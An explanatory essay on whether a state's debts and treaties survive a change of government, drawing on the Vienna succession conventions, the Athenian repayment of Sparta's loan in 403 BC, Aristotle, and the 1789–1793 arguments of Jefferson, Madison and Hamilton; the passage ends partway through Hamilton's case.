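# Continuity of states and the inheritance of obligations after a change of regime

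## How states differ from governments, and which obligations survive a change of either

When a country's government falls or loses an election, the country's treaties and debts normally stay in force, and the new government inherits them. International lawyers explain this by distinguishing the state, which continues, from the government running it at the time. Hardly anyone objects to this after an ordinary election. After a civil war, it is harder to decide whether victorious rebels must repay a foreign bank for loans that bought the weapons the old army used against them.

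Under the ordinary rule of international law, a state's debts survive a change of government because the borrower was the state itself. Some lawyers argue for exceptions, chiefly for odious debt, which is usually understood as debt that a ruler contracted without the people's consent and against their interest, from a creditor who knew this.

### The borrower and the people who sign for it

In law, a state is a lasting person that holds territory, owes debts and is party to treaties. A government is the people and offices that act for the state at a given time. When a finance minister signs a loan agreement, the state becomes the borrower, much as a company does when its director signs. A change of government, whether by election, coup or revolution, replaces the people who act for the state, but the state remains the borrower. Rebels who take power therefore take over the management of a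 state that already owes the money, rather than inheriting the debt from the old government.

State succession, unlike a change of government, occurs when one state replaces another in responsibility for a territory, as when a province breaks away, a federation falls apart, a colony becomes independent, or two states merge. *State Succession in Treaties* (Zimmermann and Devaney, 2019), an entry in a legal encyclopedia, excludes revolutions, coups, military occupation, and failed states, which have no effective government. A failed state still owes its debts, which shows that a state and its obligations can outlast its government.

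A state's obligations continue after a change of government. When the state itself changes, what passes, and to whom, depends heavily on whether one of the resulting states counts as the old one. A continuing state is one that others treat as the same legal person as before, despite changes in territory, people or government. A successor state is a new legal person that takes over territory from an earlier state. Devaney (2020), in *What Happens Next*, uses Scotland as an example. If Scotland became independent, it would be a new state, while England, Wales and Northern Ireland would continue as the United Kingdom, with the same treaties and diplomatic immunities but less territory. The break-ups of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia were less straightforward. Lawyers presume that a state continues, but they have no agreed criteria for deciding whether it does, and Devaney notes that recognition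 by other states matters a great deal.

The drafting history published alongside Aust (2009), in *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property, Archives*, goes back to 1949, when the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, chose "succession of States and Governments" as one of its topics. The two resulting conventions deal only with states, so they don't cover the most common event, one government replacing another. In that case, the continuity rule rests on the idea that the state, which owes the obligations, remains the same.

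### What the two Vienna conventions provide

Two opposite theories dominated the older debate about new states. Under universal succession, a new state takes over all of its predecessor's treaties, while under the clean slate rule it starts with none. Zimmermann and Devaney observe that universal succession suits the treaty partners and the clean slate suits a strict idea of sovereignty, but neither works for every kind of succession. The drafters in Vienna therefore wrote different rules for different kinds. The treaty rules below come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in respect of Treaties* (1978), and the debt rules come from the convention on property, archives and debts that a United Nations (1983) conference adopted. In most of these situations, the states concerned can agree on different terms.

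| Event | Treaties (1978) | Debts (1983) |
|---|---|---|
| Change of government | Outside the convention; all continue | Outside the convention; all continue |
| Territory moves from one existing state to another | The old state's treaties stop applying there and the new state's begin | An equitable share passes |
| States unite | Treaties continue, each in the area where it applied before | The united state takes all of them |
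| Secession (part breaks away, the old state survives) | Treaties continue for both the new state and the old one | The new state takes an equitable share |
| Dissolution (the old state disappears) | Treaties continue for every successor state | The successor states take equitable shares |
| Newly independent state (a former dependent territory) | Clean slate | None pass without an agreement |

Under the clean slate rule, a former colony has no duty to keep up the colonial power's treaties, but it may join most multilateral treaties that applied to its territory simply by giving notice. A treaty between two states continues only if the other party also agrees, in words or by conduct. Dumberry (2015), in *State Succession to Bilateral Treaties*, traces the multilateral rule to the right of self-determination and the bilateral rule to the principle that no state should acquire a new treaty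 partner without consenting. The same principle seems to apply after a secession or a dissolution, since a country that signed a treaty with Czechoslovakia never agreed to deal with Slovakia. Yet the 1978 rules keep bilateral treaties in force automatically in those cases, and Dumberry finds no good reason for the difference.

Even a state that starts with a clean slate inherits some obligations. A succession does not move a boundary that a treaty has fixed. It also does not cancel treaty rights and duties that attach to a particular piece of land, a principle that the International Court of Justice confirmed in 1997 in a case between Hungary and Slovakia. The drafters made an exception for foreign military bases. A former colony therefore keeps the frontiers that the colonial powers drew for it, but these provisions do not require it to keep hosting a foreign naval base.

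Zimmermann and Devaney find that state practice after the dissolutions of Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia gives some support to the 1978 rule of automatic continuity, but that practice after secessions, including South Sudan's, is too mixed to support any general rule. Dumberry also points out that a treaty binds only the states that have joined it, and a new state has not yet joined any, including the convention on succession itself. Devaney doubts that any international lawyer could confidently list the treaty obligations of a seceding state on its first day.

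The 1978 convention on the succession of states to treaties came into force on 6 November 1996. According to the United Nations' list of parties, *Convention de Vienne sur la succession d'États en matière de traités* (1978), 23 countries have joined, most recently Brazil in 2019. Eleven of them emerged from the break-up of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia and had their own successions to settle. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council is a party.

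The 1983 convention is not in force because it needs fifteen parties and has only seven. According to the United Nations' list, *Convention de Vienne sur la succession d'États en matière de biens, archives* (1983), they are Croatia, Estonia, Georgia, Liberia, North Macedonia, Slovenia and Ukraine.

The 1983 rules are still useful because they are the fullest attempt to write down what a fair division would be. When a state splits, public land and buildings go with the territory they are in, as does movable property that served the state's work there. The territory also receives the files officials need to administer it and the best available evidence of its borders. Debts pass in an "equitable proportion" that takes account of the property received, so a province that leaves with a power station should expect to take on some of the loan that built it. A former colony takes no debt unless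 it agrees to, and the agreement must not endanger its basic economic balance.

The drafters did not define "equitable" in figures. Aust, a former British legal adviser, thought this made the convention too vague to apply to particular cases, and reports that the former Yugoslav republics settled their debts by long bargaining. But he credits the convention's equitable principles with inspiring the Czechs and Slovaks to divide things roughly two to one, in line with their populations, so vague principles may be enough where both sides want to settle.

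The definition of debt causes more trouble because it covers only what a state owes to other states, international organisations and other subjects of international law. A commercial bank or a bondholder is ordinarily none of these, so the bank in the opening example would fall outside the debt rules even if the country had split in two. A separate article leaves creditors' rights unaffected but does not specify which of the two new states owes the bank its money. Fifty-four states voted for the text, 11 voted against, and 11 abstained. The record of the United Nations (1983) conference lists the opponents as Belgium, Canada, France, West Germany, Israel, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, which made up a good part of the world's lenders at the time.

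### Whose act, which state, who pays

Arguments about inherited debts often go wrong because people answer one question with an argument that belongs to another. The political theorist Sean Fleming, who wrote the book *Leviathan on a Leash* on when whole states should answer for what their leaders do, separates three questions, which he set out in E-International Relations' *Interview*:

- **Attribution**: was this an act of the state, or a private act of the person who ruled it?
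- **Identity**: is the state still the same one, despite changes in its territory, members or institutions?
- **Distribution**: who should bear the cost, given that a state can pay only through people?

In the helicopter example, attributing the loan to the state is fairly easy if the minister had authority to borrow and the money went to the army. Attribution would be much harder if the president had signed for the loan and spent it on a villa abroad. Identity is also easy, since only the government has changed. Nearly all the discomfort is about distribution, because taxpayers will repay the loan, and some of them live in the villages that the helicopters attacked.

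A rebel leader who announces that the country is new and owes nothing is making a false claim about the state's identity to escape an unfair distribution of the debt burden. A bank can make the opposite mistake by assuming that the state's continuity settles how the debt should be repaid. Continuity establishes that the same state is the debtor, but not which citizens should pay, over how many years, or whether a lender that armed one side of a civil war should take part of the loss.

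How far a state's obligations depend on its remaining the same state is debatable. In *Dr Sean Fleming*, a conversation with Wessels, Fleming said that a state's debts and obligations can last only as long as the state does. The rules on dissolution are strictly consistent with this, even though money is still owed after the debtor disappears. Under the 1983 text, when a debt passes, the old state's obligation ends and a new obligation to pay the same money arises for the successor. But if the law can require a state to pay a debt it never took on, being the same state as the borrower is not the only thing that can make a state owe.

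The 1983 rules release the people of a former colony from the colonial power's loans, but the continuity rule does not release people from the loans of a fallen dictator. Neither group consented to the borrowing, so consent cannot explain the difference. Lawyers distinguish the cases, Dumberry explains, on the ground that a colony's territory was never part of the colonial state. The colonised were therefore outside the state that borrowed, while the dictator's subjects were members of it. One of the main disagreements between defenders and critics of the continuity rule is whether membership that nobody could refuse should make people liable for the state's debts.

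### Why new governments have to pay, and the complaint against it

The case for continuity is simplest for treaties. Fleming argues in *On Sean Fleming* that if treaties bound the government or the citizens instead of the state, they would lapse whenever the government changed or one generation gave way to the next. A border settlement, for example, would lapse if the government lost an election, so neighbouring states would have a strong interest in the result.

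The argument for making debts survive a change of government rests on how lenders would otherwise behave. A loan can run for thirty years, longer than most governments last. A lender who could collect only from the government that signed would lend for short periods, at high rates, or not at all. Decent governments would suffer too, since any government can lose power. A country that wants new loans therefore has good reason to accept old debts. New states already face similar pressure. Zimmermann and Devaney report that the IMF and the World Bank have normally let a successor state take up its predecessor's membership, but only if it meets conditions that include taking on a share of any old debts.

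This argument is strong for loans that build roads and schools, but weaker for war debts, meaning money borrowed to fight the side that later governs the country. A bank that lends to an army in the sixth year of a civil war knows that its borrower may lose and can charge for the risk. If such loans lapsed when the borrower lost, fewer banks would finance governments that looked likely to fall, and many people would accept that. But a decent government facing a brutal insurgency would also find it harder to borrow.

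Continuity also removes the incentive to stage a revolution to escape debts, because the state still owes them whoever governs. If a revolution cancelled debts, a ruling clique could borrow heavily, arrange for its friends to overthrow it, and start again owing nothing. This is a reason against automatic cancellation, but it does not show that a real revolution should never cancel debts. An exception for real revolutions would require someone to distinguish them from staged ones, and it is not obvious who that would be.

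One objection to holding states responsible is that people end up paying for what was done to them. Fleming, who defends the practice, asks why Iraqis should have had to pay for a war waged by a dictator who terrorised them, and grants that by the standards of personal morality it looks like "a ghastly form of guilt-by-association". His example for debt is Mobutu, the ruler of Zaire: corrupt leaders borrow and squander the money, and the public has to repay it. He argues that officials act as the state's authorised representatives, which can make the practice politically legitimate without making it just.

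He also offers Wessels a way to judge how serious the complaint is in a given case. When the cost is diffuse, as when a national budget absorbs a debt of a million dollars, no citizen has much of an objection to paying it. Burdensome debts, like Greece's around the time of the financial crisis, are harder to justify, above all to people who were not yet born when most of the money was borrowed. On this view, the rebels' successors have a better objection if the helicopter loans use up the budget for clinics than if nobody notices the payments, and a better one still if the payments run on for forty years. The state is the same in all these cases, so a person can accept that the debt is the state's and still argue for paying less, paying later, or making the bank share the loss.

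## Athens, 403 BC: a restored democracy repays the oligarchs' loan

After a civil war in 403 BC, the Athenians had to settle who should repay a war debt. A short-lived oligarchy had borrowed from Sparta, which had just defeated Athens, to fight democrats who were trying to overthrow it. The peace agreement left the debt to the side that had borrowed, but the restored democracy repaid the Spartans from public funds. Some decades later, the philosopher Aristotle took up the general question of whether a city that has changed its constitution is still the same city.

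### The loan and the peace terms

Athens lost the Peloponnesian War in 404 BC, and the Spartan commander Lysander helped to intimidate the citizens' Assembly into handing power to thirty oligarchs. The main account of their rule is the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a history by an unknown member of Aristotle's school, which is translated in Livius' *Aristotle on the Thirty*. The Thirty governed moderately at first, then executed at least 1,500 people, partly to take their property. They promised 3,000 chosen citizens a share in the government and disarmed the rest. Isocrates adds in the *Areopagiticus*, a political essay from the following century, that they drove more than 5,000 Athenians out to Piraeus, the city's port.

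That winter, exiles under Thrasybulus seized a fort at Phyle and then a hill in Piraeus, where they defeated the Thirty. The next day the citizens who had stayed in Athens deposed the Thirty and elected ten men to end the war. Instead, the Ten asked Sparta for troops and a loan. Xenophon, in *Hellenica*, his history of the period, reports that Lysander helped the oligarchs get a loan of 100 talents, then went to gather soldiers while his brother's fleet cut off supplies to Piraeus. The orator Lysias, in *Against Eratosthenes*, a speech prosecuting one of the Thirty, gives the same figure and says that Pheidon, one of the Ten, borrowed the money to hire soldiers after failing to get an army from Sparta. It was a large sum for a defeated city. A few years later, according to Lysias' *Against Nicomachus*, Athens was too short of money to repay two talents to the Boeotians, its northern neighbours.

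The siege ended because Sparta's leaders disagreed. Pausanias, one of the two Spartan kings, did not want Lysander to take control of Athens for himself. He brought a second army, fought the men in Piraeus, and then told both Athenian sides what to propose to him and the Spartan officials in his camp. He and commissioners from Sparta worked out the settlement.

Under the agreement, Athenians would forgive what had happened in the war, but the Thirty, the Ten and some other officials had to submit accounts of their conduct before they were forgiven. Anyone who was afraid to stay could move to Eleusis, a town in Athenian territory. The settlers would govern themselves and pay their share of the common defence, but they could enter Athens only for a religious festival. Each party would separately repay what it had borrowed for the war.

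The debt to Sparta therefore belonged to the men of the city, as Athenians called the side that had fought for the oligarchy. The men of Piraeus owed only their own lenders. Sparta had brokered this arrangement, and a 2025 *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* review of the historian Joyce's *Amnesty and reconciliation in late fifth-century Athens* describes it as in many ways a Spartan mandate that both sides had to accept. If so, the creditor had approved, and perhaps dictated, a rule under which Athens as a whole did not owe the money.

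### Why the democrats paid

After peace returned, Sparta sent envoys to collect the loan. Demosthenes describes the debate in *Against Leptines*, a speech of 355 BC. Some Athenians wanted to make the city party pay, since its members had borrowed the money. Others said that everyone should pay together, as the first sign of reconciliation. Demosthenes says the people chose to share the loss "so that there should be no breach of the agreement".

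The *Constitution*, written a generation or so after Demosthenes' speech, mentions only reconciliation as a motive. It says the Athenians repaid the loan from public funds because they thought this a necessary first step towards harmony. It praises them for doing so, since victorious democrats in other cities usually redistributed the land.

The two accounts conflict over how the payment related to the peace agreement. In the *Constitution*, the agreement made each side pay its own debts, so the Athenians did more than it required. In Demosthenes' version, they paid to keep an agreement, and he doesn't mention the clause about separate debts. He may have meant the loan contract with Sparta, and he may have left out the clause because it undermined his argument. Demosthenes was attacking a law that cancelled the exemptions from costly public services which Athens had granted to its benefactors.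 He argued that a city that had kept faith with people who injured it should not break faith with people who had helped it. If the city had owed Sparta nothing, the payment was generous but a poor precedent for keeping promises.

Isocrates, by contrast, told the story as the best proof of the democrats' fairness. In his account, many people insisted that the borrowers should pay, not the besieged, but the Assembly still voted to use the treasury. All three writers were praising the restored democracy roughly half a century or more later. Xenophon, who was much closer to the events, describes the loan and the settlement but does not mention the repayment. The payment is credible because the three later accounts agree on it, but the arguments they attribute to the Assembly are less certain.

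The sources also differ on who borrowed the money. Demosthenes reports that the Thirty "are said to have borrowed" it, then calls the city party the real borrowers. In the *Constitution*, the Ten send envoys to Sparta to borrow, but two chapters later the debt is attributed to the Thirty. Xenophon says that the Thirty, who had retreated to Eleusis, and their former supporters in Athens both asked Sparta for help. Plutarch, writing about five centuries after the war, says in *Lysander* that Sparta sent the 100 talents to the Thirty. Lysias names Pheidon, one of the Ten, and his account deserves the most weight because he was speaking soon afterwards to jurors who had lived through the war. Later writers probably attributed the loan to the Thirty because they were more notorious.

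Whether the Thirty or the Ten took out the loan affects how easily it could be treated as an act of Athens. If the Thirty borrowed the money, a democrat could object that they had no right to govern, since they had taken power by intimidation. The Ten had a better claim to office because a meeting of citizens had elected them. But a democrat could object that they had exceeded their authority, since the citizens had given them full powers to end the war and they borrowed to continue it.

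Fear of Sparta probably played a part too. Athens had pulled down its walls in 404, and in *Against Nicomachus* Lysias mentions Spartan threats over late payments, although he does not identify the payments. According to the *Bryn Mawr* reviewer, Joyce thinks that recent historians have made too much of the practical uses of the reconciliation and too little of the moral principles behind it. Spartan pressure can explain why the Spartans got their money, but it explains less well why the treasury paid. The Assembly was mainly deciding how to distribute the cost among Athenians, and the Spartans had no obvious reason to care which of them the silver came from.

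The democracy had good reasons to spread the repayment widely. To charge only the city party, officials would have had to decide who belonged to it and collect from those people separately, soon after every citizen had sworn to hold no grievance over the war. A special levy would also have given the men of the city a reason to leave for Eleusis. So many of them were planning to go that the politician Archinus had closed the register of settlers early to keep them in Athens.

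The men of Piraeus accepted a loss when Athens used public money, which was partly theirs, to repay a loan that the oligarchs had used to hire soldiers against them. In a speech that Xenophon reports, Thrasybulus described their side as the poorer one.

### Aristotle on the debts of tyrants

Aristotle discusses such debts in a chapter of the *Politics* that begins with the same kind of dispute, though it does not mention the Spartan loan. When a democracy replaces an oligarchy or a tyranny, some people refuse to honour the old government's contracts. They argue that the tyrant made the contracts and the state (*polis*, also translated as "city") did not, on the grounds that some governments rest on force and do not serve the common good.

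Aristotle replies that a democracy may also rest on force. If force prevents a tyrant's acts from being acts of the state, the same is true of a violent democracy's acts. Samad (2011), in *The Fundamental Political Fact*, a study of this part of the *Politics*, points out that people can use the standards of consent and the common good against any regime, including a democratic one. Aristotle's reply could apply to the Athenian democrats, who had come home armed and with a Spartan king's help.

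Aristotle's reply works against people who want to cancel only the debts of tyrants, but it does not prove that a tyrant's contracts bind anyone. A more consistent debtor could agree with him and conclude that no government resting on force, whether tyranny or democracy, can commit the state.

Aristotle then asks what makes a state the same one over time. He considers it superficial to look only at the place and the inhabitants, because some of the people may live in one place and some in another. Athens was divided in this way while part of its population governed itself at Eleusis. Walls do not show where one city ends either. A wall around the whole Peloponnese, the southern peninsula of Greece, would not make it a single city. Babylon had walls, but part of its population reportedly had not noticed its capture three days later.

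Aristotle suggests that a city may not stay the same just because its place and stock of inhabitants do. A population may stay the same while individuals die and others are born, as a river does although its water is always changing. But a city is a partnership of citizens in a constitution, so when the constitution changes, the partnership seems to become a different one.

Aristotle supports this by comparing a state to a chorus. The same performers can form a tragic chorus and a comic one, but we count these as different choruses. Likewise, the same notes make one scale in the Dorian mode and another in the Phrygian. In both cases, the same parts are arranged differently. He concludes that a state's identity lies chiefly in its constitution, whether its inhabitants are the same or entirely different, and whether or not it keeps its name.

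"Constitution" here translates *politeia*. Samad prefers "regime" because Aristotle meant the rulers and the way of life they encourage more than a set of rules. On Samad's reading, the comic chorus is a new chorus because its goal has changed from making the audience cry to making it laugh, and a city likewise changes when its new rulers give it a new goal. Samad grants that Aristotle does not state this explanation, and that he concludes that the constitution makes a city the same city mostly by ruling out population and location.

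A chorus that sings tragedy in spring and comedy in autumn could just as well be one chorus with two programmes, so Aristotle's example is not decisive. Modern lawyers see a state under two successive governments in roughly this way. Under Aristotle's criterion, many changes of government would create a new state, but it is only one of several that philosophers have proposed for deciding whether a collective remains the same.

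This seems to give the debtors what they wanted. If the democracy is a different city from the tyranny, its citizens can say that their city never signed the contract. But Aristotle ends the chapter by saying that it is "quite another question" whether a state ought to keep its engagements when its form of government changes. He doesn't answer it, and the next chapter is about whether a good citizen must also be a good man.

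His remark exposes a gap in the debtors' argument. To conclude that a new constitution cancels a debt, they must also assume that a city owes only what it contracted itself. Aristotle offers no support for that assumption, and the 1983 rules on dissolved states contradict it. Creditors who argue from continuity alone also leave a gap, since the state that borrowed may still have a defence. Settling what happens to a particular debt therefore requires a reason for paying or refusing, as well as a view about whether the state is the same.

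### The same city, or one city again

By Aristotle's criterion, the democracy of 403 was a different city from the oligarchy that had borrowed, and arguably the same one as the democracy before 404. Several Athenian laws are consistent with this view. A decree that Andocides quotes in *On the Mysteries*, a defence speech, ordered that Athens "be governed as of old", under the laws of its early lawgivers Solon and Draco. Another law upheld private judgments from the democratic period, which Andocides says was meant to prevent people from cancelling debts and keep contracts enforceable. But a law that Demosthenes quotes in *Against Timocrates* invalidated acts and judgments from the time of the Thirty, in both private and public suits. The Athenians nevertheless repaid the oligarchs' loan from Sparta.

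The laws annulling the Thirty's acts make it less likely that the Athenians repaid the loan because they saw the oligarchs' acts as their own. But the laws don't settle the question, since a state can annul its own past judgments at home and still owe a foreign lender. The Ten also probably borrowed the money after the Thirty had fallen, so the laws might not have covered the loan.

The debate in the Assembly is better evidence. In the reports by Demosthenes and Isocrates, nobody argues that the whole city had contracted the loan. The case for joint payment was that it would reconcile the two sides. Demosthenes' own explanation suggests that the city was a party to the loan agreement, since only a party can break one. But he needed a precedent for keeping promises, and his version is hard to square with the peace terms in the *Constitution*. The Athenians more probably paid to become one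 city again. Sharing the payment made the besiegers and the besieged joint debtors, despite any remaining hostility. The separate community at Eleusis lasted until 401, when Athens reabsorbed the settlers after killing their generals.

By 355 BC the repayment had become part of how Athenians saw themselves. Demosthenes cited it to a jury as proof of the Athenians' truthful and honest character when he urged the jurors to honour promises to benefactors. "You consented to pay money to those who had injured you," he told them, although few of them can have been old enough to vote on the repayment nearly fifty years earlier.

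## Jefferson, Madison and Hamilton, 1789 to 1793: whether a generation or a revolution ends a nation's obligations

Demosthenes credited his jurors with a decision that their fathers and grandfathers had made. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then American minister in Paris, argued that a nation's debts cannot pass down in this way and lapse once most of the adults who contracted them have died. James Madison, a leading member of the first Congress under the US Constitution, replied with several objections.

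By 1793 Jefferson was secretary of state, and French revolutionaries had beheaded the king with whom the United States had made its treaties. Alexander Hamilton, the secretary of the Treasury, wanted to suspend the treaties, while Jefferson insisted that they still bound both nations. The sudden fall of a government, like the replacement of a population over decades, leaves a promise to be kept by people who did not make it.

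### Jefferson's argument from the rights of the living

Jefferson put his case to Madison on 6 September 1789, in the letter *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. He took it as self-evident "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a term from Roman law for the right to use something and enjoy its produce without using it up. A person with the usufruct of an orchard may eat the apples but may not fell the trees. The dead, Jefferson added, have no rights over the earth at all. He then reasoned in steps:

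1. When a man dies, the land he occupied goes back to society. His children or his creditors may receive it, but only because society's laws give it to them.
2. By natural right, then, nobody can charge his land or his successors with his debts. If he could, he might consume several generations' produce in his own lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead.
3. The rights of a society are no more than the sum of its members' rights, so all the members together cannot do this either.
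4. The law can make a man's heirs pay his creditors, because the heirs live under that law. No higher society stands over two generations of a nation, so "one generation is to another as one independant nation to another".
5. A generation can therefore contract only the debts that it can repay while it lives.

To work out how long a generation could borrow for, Jefferson first imagined one whose members were all born on the same day, came of age at 21 and died together at 55, since mortality tables gave people of 21 an average of 34 more years. At 21 they could borrow for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real people are born and die every day, so for them he proposed a constant term, running from the date of the contract until most of the people who were adults on that date had died.

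*The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Sloan 1993) calls much of Jefferson's letter commonplace for its time, since writers on natural law had described the earth as a common stock from at least the seventeenth century. Jefferson used this idea to calculate how many years a generation's obligations could last.

### Nineteen years then, thirty years now

Jefferson took his figures from the French naturalist Buffon, whose table listed 23,994 deaths by age. He imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at those ages. Its population stays at 617,703, of whom 348,417 are over 21. Half of those adults will be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. The term is much shorter than 34 years because most of the adults alive on any day are well past 21.

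The same method works with a current life table. Suppose that 100,000 Americans are born every year and die at the rates that Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, report. Let T(x) be the number of people over age x, which the table gives directly in its column of years lived above each age. After t years, the surviving members of today's adult population will be exactly the people over 21 + t. Jefferson's term is therefore the t that solves

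T(21 + t) = ½ T(21).

The table has T(21) = 5,812,874, half of which is 2,906,437. T(51) is 2,907,925, so t is almost exactly 30 years. Starting from 18, the usual voting age today, gives 31.4 years. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses 2023 death rates, gives about 29 years for men and 31 for women. All these figures assume that population size and death rates stay constant. If death rates keep falling, the term will be longer.

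A thirty-year loan would have exceeded Jefferson's limit by eleven years in 1789, but would just fit within it today. That is odd for a law of nature, since the limit changed because people live longer, which has nothing to do with what they owe their creditors. Jefferson accepted that the limit would also vary between countries, and said that the mortality tables needed correcting for climate and occupation. On his view, a lender's claim would expire sooner in a country where people died younger.

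Jefferson illustrated the rule with two imaginary loans from Genoa. In the first, Louis XIV and Louis XV borrow so much that the interest, at 5 per cent, equals the entire net income from the land of France. If the debt passed to the next generation, the French would have to hand their country to the Genoese. Jefferson thought this absurd, because people get their right to the soil from nature and owe their predecessors nothing for it.

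In Jefferson's second example, Louis XV's generation borrows money to "eat, drink, and be merry in our day". It pays no interest for 19 years, after which France must pay 12⅝ per cent a year for ever. This is equivalent to the same 5 per cent rate with the first 19 years' interest added to the debt. At 5 per cent compound interest, 100 livres grow to 100 × 1.05¹⁹ = 252.70 livres over 19 years, and 5 per cent of that is 12.63 livres a year, almost exactly Jefferson's 12⅝. The lenders would get an ordinary return, and by the date of the first payment more than half of the adults who had spent the money would be dead.

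Few people would want to enforce that second loan. But it combines a long delay with pure waste, so it doesn't show whether the delay alone would release the next generation.

The derivation is weakest where Jefferson moves from a generation that dies in a single day to a population that is always changing. A real society, unlike his imaginary one, never has a day when every debtor is dead. If a nation's debt were only the sum of its members' debts, it would shrink a little with each death. After 19 years, half of the original adults would still be alive and owe half the money, yet Jefferson cancels all of it. Until then, his rule also binds people who came of age after the signing and agreed to nothing, and by the nineteenth year they make up half of all adults. To defend the cut-off, he has to say that a majority can bind everyone for as long as most of the adults of its time survive, but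 that voting rule does not follow from a premise about who owns the earth.

Jefferson's proposal was milder than the argument behind it. He wanted France's new constitution to declare that any part of a future debt still unpaid after 19 years would be void. Lenders would know this beforehand, and governments would find it harder to borrow for wars, which Jefferson blamed partly on careless moneylenders. He did not ask France to repudiate its existing debt, which he thought it could easily pay, so that paying was a matter of honour or expediency. He hoped that the United States would adopt the principle too, since it owed nothing that it could not repay within the lifetimes of the living and nobody could accuse it of dodging its creditors. A person can reject his argument and still like the proposal, because it deceives no one who lends after it becomes law.

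Jefferson then extended the principle from debts to constitutions and laws. Each one, he wrote, expires after 19 years, and to enforce it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right". He anticipated the objection that people can always repeal a law they dislike, and answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation can protect a law that most people oppose. In France the principle would also let the nation abolish feudal privileges and take back land given to the church, and any compensation would be a matter of generosity.

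### Madison's objections

Madison replied on 4 February 1790. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he called Jefferson's idea that one generation cannot bind another a great one, then divided a society's acts into constitutions, laws that a legislature cannot revoke at will, and ordinary laws. He placed public debts in the second group, where he thought Jefferson's idea needed exceptions in theory as well as in practice.

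Madison argued that if nature gives the earth to the living, it gives them the earth only in its natural state. The dead also left improvements, and the living who benefit from them take on an obligation. This is a good reply to Jefferson's premise, because the French of 1789 had inherited roads and harbours along with the soil. But it does not establish Madison's further claim that the living can meet this obligation only by carrying out the wishes of the people who made the improvements. Someone who digs a canal across a neighbour's farm may deserve something for it, but is not entitled to decide how much.

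Madison also argued that a nation may borrow for the benefit of people not yet born. A war to repel a conqueror protects many generations, and he thought the United States had taken on its own debt mainly for posterity. Nineteen years might be too short to repay such sums. Under Jefferson's rule, the generation that fought the war would also have to pay for nearly all of it, which seems unfair if its grandchildren gain as much as it does. But any government borrowing for a war can claim to be protecting future generations, who cannot yet object.

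Madison wrote that the debts passed to the living must not exceed the advances that the dead made to them, and he admitted that few national debts would pass this test. The Genoese loan would fail it. Madison and Jefferson therefore agreed about wasteful borrowing but not about useful borrowing. Madison's test also doesn't depend on whether the nation is still the same one, because it makes people liable for what they received, regardless of who contracted the debt.

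Madison's practical objections were mostly about laws. If every law expired on a known date, the rights that depend on those laws, including most property rights, would expire too unless the legislature renewed the laws in time. People who wanted to keep the existing distribution of property would fight those who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the date approached, people would see less reason to work hard, and shrewd speculators would profit from the uncertainty. A constitution that lapsed so often would never gain the respect that comes with age, and the country might have no government at all between one constitution and the next. Madison also answered Jefferson's remarks about repeal by arguing that the obstacles that can stop a majority from repealing a bad law can equally stop it from renewing a good one.

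This argument is convincing about property and constitutions, but it hardly applies to debts. A 19-year legal limit on public loans would cause no crisis in the nineteenth year, because lenders would write shorter contracts.

In his last and strongest objection, Madison asked why a majority's vote should bind the minority at all. He thought that no law of nature required this and that people must first have agreed to it unanimously. But those born later took no part in that agreement. Unless their silence counted as assent, majority decisions would not bind them when they came of age, and everyone would have to vote again on every law each time a new member joined.

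Jefferson's rule depends on tacit assent as much as Madison's does. A person who turns 21 the day after the nation signs a loan must help to repay it for 19 years without having voted for it. If that person's silence counts as assent for 19 years, Jefferson needs to explain why it does not in the twentieth.

The doctrine of tacit assent also has a weakness, because silence is poor evidence of agreement where speaking up is dangerous. A subject of Louis XV who said nothing about a loan may only have wanted to stay out of prison. Madison conceded that the doctrine could be dangerous in practice, and hoped that well-designed government would limit the harm. His argument therefore supports the debts of a government that people can criticise and vote out better than those of a despot.

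Madison didn't reject Jefferson's principle altogether. He would have been pleased to see Congress announce it as a curb on a generation tempted to burden its successors, but he had little hope that the politicians he knew would do so.

### Hamilton's case for suspending the French treaties

The United States made two treaties with Louis XVI in 1778, during its war of independence. In the treaty of alliance it guaranteed France's islands in the West Indies. The treaty of commerce let French warships and privateers (private ships licensed to capture enemy vessels) bring their captures into American ports. It also barred France's enemies from fitting out privateers there. By April 1793 France was a republic and was at war with Britain, the Netherlands, Austria and Prussia. If the treaty of alliance was still binding, the Americans might have to help defend the islands against the British navy.

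President Washington sent his cabinet a list of questions on 18 April, in a letter included in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Primary Sources from the Early Republic*, and asked its members to come to his house at nine the next morning. Jefferson suspected that the questions were really Hamilton's, according to a note to the Papers of the War Department's *Questions Regarding the War Between France & Great Britain*. All four members agreed at the meeting, according to Mount Vernon's *Neutrality Proclamation*, that the president should declare American neutrality and receive Edmond-Charles Genet, the Republic's new minister, but they disagreed about the treaties.

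Teaching American History's *Cabinet Paper to the President* contains the core of Hamilton's written case. He began by conceding without reservation that a nation may change its government. He also conceded that the French treaties were "real". In older legal writing, a real treaty binds the nation, while a personal treaty binds only the ruler who made it. Hamilton therefore could not argue that the treaties had ended with Louis's death.

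Hamilton argued that a nation's right to choose its government lets it provide for its own happiness but gives it no power over the happiness of its allies. If a revolution makes a treaty useless, dangerous or harmful to the other party, he reasoned, that party may renounce it. Because nobody yet knew what kind of government France would end up with, he thought the United States should treat its treaties with France as suspended and decide later whether to revive them or give them up.

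Hamilton also doubted that the men in power had a right to speak for France. *Hamilton versus Jefferson in the Washington Administration* points out that he found no fault with the constitutional monarchy the king had accepted. The book dates his objections from the later rising in which an assembly suspended the king. Hamilton held that the assembly had no authority to do this.

In *The Works of Alexander Hamilton*, Hamilton also argued that if the United States could drop the alliance and chose to keep it, this would amount to making a new alliance during a war, and France's enemies could treat it as a hostile act. He added that France had itself declared parts of the old monarchy's treaties void, so it could hardly complain if others did the same. He also asked whether, if Britain captured a French island and announced that it was holding it for the next king, a treaty with Louis XVI would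 oblige the Americans to rescue part of his dominions from his own heir.

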